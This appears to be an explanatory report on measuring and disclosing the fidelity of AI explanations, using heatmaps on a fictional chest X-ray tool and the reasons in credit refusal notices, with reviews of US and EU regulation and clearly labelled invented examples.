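The card describes an explanation method in four items and scores it on four criteria. The table shows how a developer might complete the card for a fictional tool that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and explains each flag with a heatmap. All entries in the last column are fictional.

| Item | What the developer reports | Fictional entry |
|---|---|---|
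| Method | Name, type, description, reference and software | Grad-CAM, a local post-hoc heatmap |
| Context of use | The audience, the task and the model | Radiologists and emergency doctors checking a flag from an image classifier |
| Limitations and recommendations | Assumptions, known failures and advice on use | Less faithful for patients with a chest tube; no tests on children; read the whole scan first |
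| Validation setting | The design of the tests | 1,000 flagged scans from three hospitals, 200 of them showing a chest tube |
| Consistency | Whether similar images get similar heatmaps | Highlighted areas overlap by 0.81 after a 5-degree rotation |
| Plausibility | Whether the heatmap agrees with experts | Hottest point is where a radiologist would look for a collapsed lung in 710 scans |
| Fidelity | Whether the heatmap matches how the model works | Covering the highlighted area removes the flag in 620 scans; covering a random area of the same size does so in 110 |
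| Usefulness | Whether the heatmap helps with the task | 12 radiologists are right on 84% of scans with it and 83% without it |

A heatmap's meaning depends on the software's task. For a classifier, it marks the regions that contributed to one result. For software that outlines a tumour, it has to explain a separate decision for every pixel, so faithfulness scores from one kind of tool are weak evidence about the other.

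The limitations item contains most of what a clinician needs. Lago and colleagues want it to list the conditions in which the method fails or misleads, and the assumptions the method relies on, such as that the underlying model stays the same. If the developer retrains the model, the old scores may no longer apply.

Usefulness is the only score that requires a new study with clinicians, because a developer can calculate the other three from existing data. Lago and colleagues divide usefulness into clinical relevance and interpretability. A heatmap for a tool that rates breast density, for example, is clinically relevant only if it marks the dense tissue. They suggest that clinicians do the task with and without the explanation. A useful explanation should make them more accurate or faster. The one-point improvement in the fictional entry would be weak evidence of a benefit.

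The card is a research proposal, not an FDA rule. It doesn't set passing scores or require a particular measure of fidelity. As the paper describes it, the card also has no item for results by patient group, so a developer would have to add them, as the fictional developer does under limitations.

Reporting plausibility and fidelity separately also hides how many heatmaps look right but fail the fidelity test, and these are the most misleading ones. In the example, 710 heatmaps look right and 620 pass, so anywhere from 90 to 380 could look right and fail, depending on how many do both. A developer can count these heatmaps directly and should report the number.

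### What clinicians want to know

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted guidance they could act on, such as how to use an AI's output in their existing work, more than they wanted technical transparency. The AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures. A developer who writes a label without asking clinicians may therefore include the wrong information.

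The clinicians' preferences also depended on their role and setting. An emergency doctor deciding whether to call a radiologist may need only a sentence, while the radiologist may want to know how the heatmap performs on portable X-rays.

This study was small, came from one country, and concerned decision support in general, not the fidelity of explanations. It suggests that any fidelity figure should come with an instruction, but it doesn't show that clinicians would find the figure useful.

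Showing too much detail can also slow people down. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment by Fuxin and colleagues in which people took 140% longer to answer questions when they saw structured attention graphs, a detailed kind of explanation. Ordinary heatmaps did not slow them down. Fuxin and colleagues then redesigned the graphs with interactive arrows, which cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%, so the design was part of the problem.

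### An illustrative label

The label below is for the fictional chest X-ray tool, and its numbers are invented.

> Read the whole X-ray before you look at the colours. The colours mark the areas that the software estimates most influenced its result. They do not outline a collapsed lung, and an area without colour may still be abnormal. In tests on 1,000 scans, covering the highlighted area changed the result in 620. This patient has a chest tube. In patients with chest tubes, covering the highlighted area changed the result in only 84 of 200 scans, so do not rely on the heatmap here.

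The last paragraph would appear only for patients with a chest tube.

When the developer covered the highlighted area, the flag disappeared in 620 of the 1,000 scans and remained in the other 380. In those 380, the model may have relied on something outside the highlighted area, or that area may have been one of several pieces of evidence, each enough for a flag. So 620 is not exactly the number of correct heatmaps, and it doesn't mean that the patient has a 62% chance of a collapsed lung.

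Some of the 620 changes may have occurred only because a partly covered X-ray is unlike the images the model was trained on, but covering random areas removed the flag in just 110 scans.

Covering the highlighted area changed the result in 67% of scans (536 of 800) from patients without a chest tube and 42% of scans from patients with one. The 95% confidence intervals are 64% to 70% and 35% to 49%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If covering a random area changed the result for 11% of patients in both groups, the difference would also be unlikely to come from the model being less sensitive to covered areas when there is a tube.

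The tests don't support several conclusions that a clinician might naturally draw:

- **The colours are in the right place, so the diagnosis is right.** The developer did not measure whether well-placed heatmaps go with correct diagnoses.
- **The red area is very likely to be diseased.** Every heatmap has a warmest spot, even when the model's estimate of risk is low.
- **The model saw what I see there.** Colours beside a chest tube could mean that the model detected air around the lung, or that it detected the tube.

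Even a good label may not be enough to justify showing heatmaps for patients with chest tubes. Suppose a heatmap counts as right only if it passes the covering test, and 42% pass. By the pass-mark formula given earlier, showing the heatmap is then justified only if a wrong one does less than about 70% as much harm as a right one does good. A hospital that expects more harm than that should withhold the heatmap and tell the clinician why.

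### Weak and strong versions

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Weak, general | "Heatmaps are approximate and may not reflect the AI's reasoning. Always use clinical judgement." |
| Weak, technical | "Explanation fidelity: 0.62 (single-step deletion, blurred replacement)." |
| Strong | The illustrative label above |

The general warning is true of every heatmap, so it gives a clinician no reason to trust one less than another. The technical version is more informative for a specialist, but a clinician can't tell whether 0.62 is good or what to do about it. The strong version describes what happened in the test, identifies the patients for whom the heatmap did worse, and gives an instruction.

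However, a clinician can't tell from the disclosure whether the scan on the screen is one of the 620 or one of the 380. The software could check by covering the highlighted area of that scan and running the model again, then hide the heatmap if the result stayed the same. One reason to try this is that people in the income prediction experiments benefited from seeing the AI's record on similar cases.

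Hiding heatmaps that fail the check would affect some patients more than others. In the example, 58% of patients with a chest tube would have no heatmap, compared with 33% of the rest. Passing the check also wouldn't prove that a heatmap is faithful, since covering a random area sometimes changes the result too.

A hospital should test any of these versions before relying on it. It could show clinicians the same scans with the general warning, with the strong label and with no label, then count their mistakes separately for heatmaps that pass the covering test and those that fail it.

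### Dividing the content between screen, manual and training

| Place | Content |
|---|---|
| Screen | What the colours mean, the main test result, one instruction, and a warning for the patients it concerns |
| Manual | The completed card, the way the developer covered each area, the results for random areas, results by group with confidence intervals, the model version and the test date |
| Training | Practice scans, including a well-placed heatmap that fails the test, colours over a chest tube, and a collapsed lung outside the colours |

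The manual's main readers are the people who choose, approve and monitor the tool, since few clinicians will open it while treating a patient. These readers need enough detail to repeat the tests after an update.

Mingels and Penders found that the Dutch clinicians developed their own expertise by experimenting with AI systems, and practice scans let clinicians learn in the same way. Training can also show them what happened to the model's output when the developer covered the highlighted area, which is feedback they would rarely get on a ward.

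The clinicians in that study also said they had little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors and uncertainty. The screen should therefore include a way to report a suspicious heatmap, and the manual should name the person who will investigate it.

### What the rules require in December 2026

None of the US and EU provisions described below requires a developer to measure or report how faithful an explanation is, though some require or recommend related information.

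In 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision support software from FDA regulation as a medical device. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, which rules out tools that put heatmaps on scans. A tool that calculates sepsis risk from a patient's records might qualify if it meets the other conditions.

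The FDA's current guidance on that exemption is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to National Law Review, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients, list the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The software should also give clinicians relevant information about the patient and any "unknowns", so that they can review the basis for a recommendation themselves. A developer could reasonably treat a known weakness in the explanation as one of these unknowns, but the FDA doesn't ask for a fidelity test.

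*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address. It also notes the FDA's position that clinicians may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation when a decision is time-critical, a term the FDA does not define. A sepsis alert that needs a response within minutes might therefore fall outside the exemption, however faithful its explanation is.

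In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for machine-learning medical devices. The principles encourage manufacturers to describe a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. They are not binding and do not include a test of whether a description of that logic is faithful.

Separate US rules cover the electronic health record software that hospitals use, which the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, together often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rules, lists the subjects, including the tool's funding, intended population, training data, known risks, validation and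 performance. The required facts do not cover how faithful the tool's explanations are.

This requirement is about to end. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, its proposal for the HTI-5 rule, ONC planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and "fully remove" the model card requirements. The final rule removes only 14 criteria but still drops the model cards. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, so the duty to provide the 31 facts applies until then.

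ONC justified the removal by saying that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards were mainly for hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. Clinicians' rare use of the cards supports keeping the on-screen text short, but is a poor argument for abolishing the full record. Nonalgorithmic also notes that many decision support tools in health records are outside the FDA's device review.

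Hospitals can still ask for the information themselves. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase agreements and to require the facts again with every model update. A hospital that wants to know about fidelity would have to add that requirement, for example by asking for a completed explainability card with results by patient group.

The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader duty, but it does not yet apply. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to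 AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

Medical device companies wanted to meet the AI requirements through existing device law alone. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, confirms that they did not get this exemption. But the amended Act lets the European Commission limit particular requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection, so device makers' duties could still shrink before 2028.

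Under Article 13, the instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. They must also describe, where applicable, the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This last requirement comes closest to covering the fidelity of explanations, but doesn't mention it. The maker of the fictional X-ray tool could arguably satisfy it by stating that the tool produces Grad-CAM heatmaps, without reporting that 380 of 1,000 failed the covering test.

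## Writing the disclosure for lenders and for people refused credit

Disclosure in lending needs two documents. The company that supplies the explanation tool should give the lender a technical report on how often the tool's reasons are right. The lender should then give each refused applicant a short notice with reasons it has checked. An average fidelity score belongs only in the technical report, because an applicant can't act on it.

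### What US law requires of the notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, set the rules for the notice. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the main federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), quotes the main provisions. A lender must give specific reasons, including the principal ones, so it can't just write that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. According to the official interpretations, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

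A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the official example, in which a notice may give "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. This can hide errors when a tool ignores whether feature scores are positive or negative, as some in the FinRegLab study did. A notice could then give "length of credit history" as a reason when a long history had helped, and the applicant would assume the history was too short.

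Applicants may also receive a second list, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and up to four factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of inquiries. These factors explain the score, not the lender's decision, so disclosing them does not satisfy the ECOA requirement.

A footnote in the 2022 circular described post-hoc explanations as approximations of a model and said that lenders must be able to validate them, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of car lenders, some of whose models used more than a thousand variables. The lenders had not checked that their way of selecting reasons gave accurate results, and the examiners told them to test it.

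The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), as one of nearly 70 guidance documents withdrawn (CFPB, *Semi-Annual Report to Congress*). This removed the regulator's statement about validation but left the duty to be accurate, which comes from Regulation B. Circulars impose no legal requirements on outside parties (CFPB, *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*). A lender that has never tested whether its stated reasons are accurate still cannot know whether it complies.

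It is doubtful whether a replacement exists. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade article by the head of a risk-management company, reports that the agency issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026 with much the same message. The CFPB's *Recent updates* does not list the circular, but that page is mostly press releases and reports. A missing page also proves little, because Ncontracts' *July 2026 Regulatory Update* (2026) reports that fifteen years of content began disappearing from the agency's website in May.

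Liput's description of the new circular closely matches the 2022 circular, whose number differs by one digit, so Liput may have confused the two. Lenders should cite Regulation B, which requires accurate reasons whether or not the new circular exists.

### The tool provider's report to the lender

| Item | What the provider should report |
|---|---|
| Measure | What counts as a correct reason, and how often a randomly chosen reason passes the same test |
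| Test data | How many refused applicants, from which months, and whether the model was trained on them |
| Results by model | A separate result for each model and version the lender uses |
| Results by group | The number tested and the number passed in each group, with confidence intervals |
| Correlated features | Which features the tool combines into one reason, and why |
| Retesting | Which changes make the results out of date, and a routine check for changes nobody noticed |

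The test should use people whom the lender's own model refused. Reasons for a refusal mean little if the model would have approved the person, as with some applicants in the FinRegLab study.

The paragraph below shows how a provider might summarise its results. The tool, the lender and all the numbers are invented.

> We tested the reasons our tool gave for 2,000 applicants refused by version 4 of your credit card model between January and March. The model was not trained on these applicants. For each one, we took the factor behind the first reason, replaced its value with that of a typical applicant just inside your approval line, and ran the model again. The reason passed if the predicted risk of default fell by at least 1 percentage point. The first reason passed for 1,780 applicants (89%), compared with 360 (18%) when we replaced a randomly chosen factor instead. It passed for 1,468 of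 1,600 applicants aged 30 or over (92%), but for only 312 of 400 younger applicants (78%). We recommend checking younger applicants' reasons individually before you send notices. For the simpler model you use for store cards, 940 of 1,000 first reasons passed (94%). We combine card balances, unused credit and the share of the limit in use into one factor, because they nearly always move together. We have not tested whether the results differ by race. We recommend testing again if you retrain a model, change a data supplier or move the approval line, or if fewer than 170 reasons pass in a monthly sample of 200.

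The 95% confidence intervals are 90% to 93% for the older applicants and 74% to 82% for the younger ones, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Younger applicants are a fifth of the people tested but account for 88 of the 220 failures (40%).

The provider also has to choose a threshold for the monthly alarm. If the alarm goes off when fewer than 170 in a sample of 200 pass, and the true pass rate stays at 89%, it will go off by chance in about 3% of months, or roughly once every three years. If the rate drops to 80%, the alarm will go off in the first month about 95% of the time. A stricter alarm would catch smaller drops but would also waste more of the lender's time on false alarms.

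### Testing by group after April 2026

US lenders now have less reason to pay for the group results, because Regulation B stopped recognising disparate impact this year. Under that doctrine, a lender is liable for a neutral-looking policy that disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender could defend the policy by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

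On 22 April 2026 the agency issued a rule that removes this test and states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule took effect on 21 July.

The disparate impact doctrine pushed lenders to compare approvals and prices between groups, though it never required them to compare the fidelity of explanations. A lender that has already estimated its applicants' race for the first purpose can compare explanations with little extra work. In examinations published in January 2025, the CFPB found racial disparities at credit card lenders and told them to search for less discriminatory models. A lender that stops comparing approvals and prices may lose the group data it would need to test explanations.

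Some evidence suggests that lenders are cutting back. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in May to overturn the rule, alleges that lenders have already reduced or ended their demand for the work of two fair-lending consultancies. One of them, SolasAI, makes software that detects and explains discrimination in credit models. Both consultancies are plaintiffs, so they have an interest in showing harm, and the complaint gives no figures for the lost work.

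Some legal reasons for testing remain. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* points out that lenders still cannot use neutral criteria as intentional proxies for protected characteristics, and that state laws and the Fair Housing Act may still impose disparate-impact liability.

A lender must also still give each refused applicant accurate reasons, whatever the law on disparate impact. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the explanations were wrong for 40 of the 200 people in group B. If those 40 people had been refused, the lender would have to give every one of them accurate reasons. Testing by group is a quick way to find where the wrong notices are concentrated, even for a lender that has no interest in fairness.

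Outsiders will find it harder to do this for small businesses, because a second rule, issued on 1 May 2026, removed the reasons for denial from the data that small-business lenders must report.

### One refusal, from scores to reasons

In this invented example, a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 12%. Its model predicts a 20% risk for a credit card applicant. The explanation tool compares the applicant with a typical customer just below the cutoff, whose predicted risk is 11%, and uses SHAP to divide the 9-point difference among the features. The lender's software then matches the four features with the largest SHAP scores to a checklist of stock reasons.

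| Feature | Applicant | Comparison customer | Score, in points | Reason on the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of newest credit account | 2 months | 20 months | +3.4 | Limited credit experience |
| Share of card limits in use | 78% | 45% | +2.7 | Balances too high for credit limits |
| Credit applications in six months | 6 | 2 | +1.9 | Too many recent applications |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 38% | 30% | +1.6 | Debt too high for income |
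| Age of oldest credit account | 14 years | 9 years | −0.8 | None |
| All other features | | | +0.2 | None |

The first reason is wrong. The applicant's 14 years of credit experience lowered the predicted risk, and an account opened two months ago raised it. The checklist has no entry for new accounts, so whoever set up the software chose the closest entry. Under Regulation B's instructions for its sample forms, a lender does not comply "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed".

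The error does harm because the applicant may try to prove a long credit history that the lender already knows about. If a fraudster opened the applicant's newest account, the applicant would have no reason to look for it.

The provider's test would not detect this error because the lender makes it afterwards, when turning the feature into words. The test changes the feature behind the first reason, the age of the newest account, and passes because the predicted risk falls by 1.6 points. A provider that doesn't see the finished notices can't test the wording.

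### Checking each reason by rerunning the model

The lender can catch the mistake by starting from the sentence the applicant will read. Someone first writes down which data each sentence describes. The software then changes only those data and runs the model again. If $x$ is the applicant's data and $x^{(r)}$ is the same data after changing what reason $r$ describes, the reason passes when

$$f(x)-f(x^{(r)})\ge t$$

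where $f$ is the predicted risk and $t$ is the smallest drop worth reporting, here 1 percentage point.

| What the lender changes | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0% |
| Oldest account is 20 years old instead of 14 | 20.0% |
| Newest account is 20 months old instead of 2 | 18.4% |
| 2 recent applications instead of 6 | 19.9% |
| Both the newest account and the applications | 14.7% |
| 45% of card limits in use instead of 78% | 17.3% |
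| Debt payments are 30% of income instead of 38% | 18.4% |

"Limited credit experience" fails because more experience would not have lowered the risk. "Too many recent applications" also fails, despite its SHAP score of 1.9. In this model, a new account alone adds 5.2 points to the comparison customer's risk and the extra applications alone add 3.7, but together they add only 5.3. The applications therefore add 3.7 points if they are counted before the new account and 0.1 if they are counted after it. The SHAP score is the average of these two figures.

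But dropping the applications from the notice would be a mistake, because they make up 3.7 points of the risk that remains once the account is older. It is best to combine the applications and the account's age into one reason, because changing both lowers the risk by 5.3 points, more than changing any other reason on the list. The lender should therefore test the stated reasons together as well as one at a time.

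The check must also cover missing reasons, because Regulation B does not allow a lender to leave out a principal one. Suppose the lender groups its features into 40 factors. For each refusal, changing each factor once takes 40 model runs, and testing every combination of the four stated reasons takes another 11. At 50,000 refusals a year, that is about 2.6 million runs, which takes little compute for most tabular models. To find every pair of factors that matters only in combination, the lender would need to test all 780 pairs for each refusal, or 39 million runs a year.

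Rerunning the model has limits. If the software lowers the share of card limits in use but leaves the balances unchanged, it creates an applicant who could not exist, and the model's output may be meaningless. Features that depend on each other have to change together. The choice of comparison customer also affects which reasons pass, so the lender should choose that customer in advance. The check also can't find errors in the data. It can confirm that the model responded to a recorded figure of 78%, but the applicant may be the only one who knows that the true figure is 28%.

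### What EU law adds

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar problem on 27 February 2025, in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. EU data protection law gives people subject to such automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The customer argued that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it.

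The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

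The word "actually" brings this close to a requirement of fidelity, although the court did not say how to measure fidelity or how much is enough. The reruns provide the kind of information the court described. The lender could tell the applicant that if they had been using 45% of their card limits, the estimate would have been 17.3% instead of 20%. SHAP scores are a poor substitute because they don't show how much a change in the data would change the result.

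In this case the duty fell on the company that calculated the score, not on the phone company that used it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act requires the user of the system, such as a lender, to give people who ask a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, if the person believes these harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. To answer, a lender would need good information from the system's provider, which is partly the purpose of Article 13.

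The start date of Article 86 is unclear. It was originally 2 August 2026, but the amendment of July 2026 moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so an applicant could argue that it already applies. A lender could reply that nothing counts as high-risk until the postponed rules take effect. Lenders already have to comply with the data protection ruling, so they gain little by waiting.

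### Whether the notice should admit that its reasons are approximate

There is a good case for telling applicants that the stated reasons may be wrong. They can't query the model, and an unqualified list of reasons looks certain. The lender in the invented report knows that the first reason fails for 22% of younger applicants. If it doesn't tell them, some may spend months fixing the wrong problem. A warning could prompt them to ask for a review.

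A warning doesn't make an inaccurate reason lawful in the United States. Regulation B requires the reasons to describe accurately what the lender considered, so a lender that writes "these reasons may be wrong" in a notice comes close to admitting a violation. Lenders might also treat the warning as a substitute for testing.

A general warning has the same weakness here as in a hospital. With 50,000 refusals a year and a pass rate of 89%, the warning would appear on all 50,000 notices, although only 5,500 would give a wrong first reason. None of the experiments described earlier tested notices on people refused credit, so it is unknown how they would react.

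Checking each notice is better, because the lender can correct the 5,500 before sending them. If a reason fails the check, the software can replace it with one that passes or send the case to staff. If staff can't find accurate reasons, the lender shouldn't base the refusal on that model. More of the younger applicants' cases would go to staff, so the lender should make sure these applicants don't wait longer for an answer.

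The notice should still tell applicants that the reasons given may be accurate but incomplete, and that addressing them may not lead to approval, since applicants often want to know whether it will. In the FinRegLab study, improving the four features identified by the best tools brought only 13% of applicants below the cut-off for refusal. Including this warning doesn't conflict with the duty to be accurate.

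The notice for the applicant above could then read as follows. This example is invented and leaves out the standard legal text a real notice needs.

> We have refused your application for a credit card. A computer model estimated the risk that you would fall seriously behind on payments, and the estimate was above our limit. These were the main reasons:
>
> 1. You opened a credit account 2 months ago and applied for credit 6 times in the past 6 months.
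> 2. You are using 78% of the limits on your cards.
> 3. Your debt payments take up 38% of your income.
>
> We checked each reason by changing the figures and running the model again. The model also uses other information, so improving one of these figures may not be enough for approval. If any figure is wrong, please contact us. A member of staff will correct it and reconsider your application.

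The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* confirms that a notice does not have to use the term "adverse action", so "refused" is fine. The notice also gives the applicant's own figures, which Regulation B does not require. The figures let someone with a 28% balance spot the mistake at once, whereas "balances too high for credit limits" might sound plausible to anyone who had just been refused.

Before changing its letters, a lender could test this by giving volunteers a made-up credit file and a notice with one wrong figure, then counting how many find the error. Two other groups would get the same file, one with only the stock reasons and the other with the stock reasons and a general warning that they are approximate.
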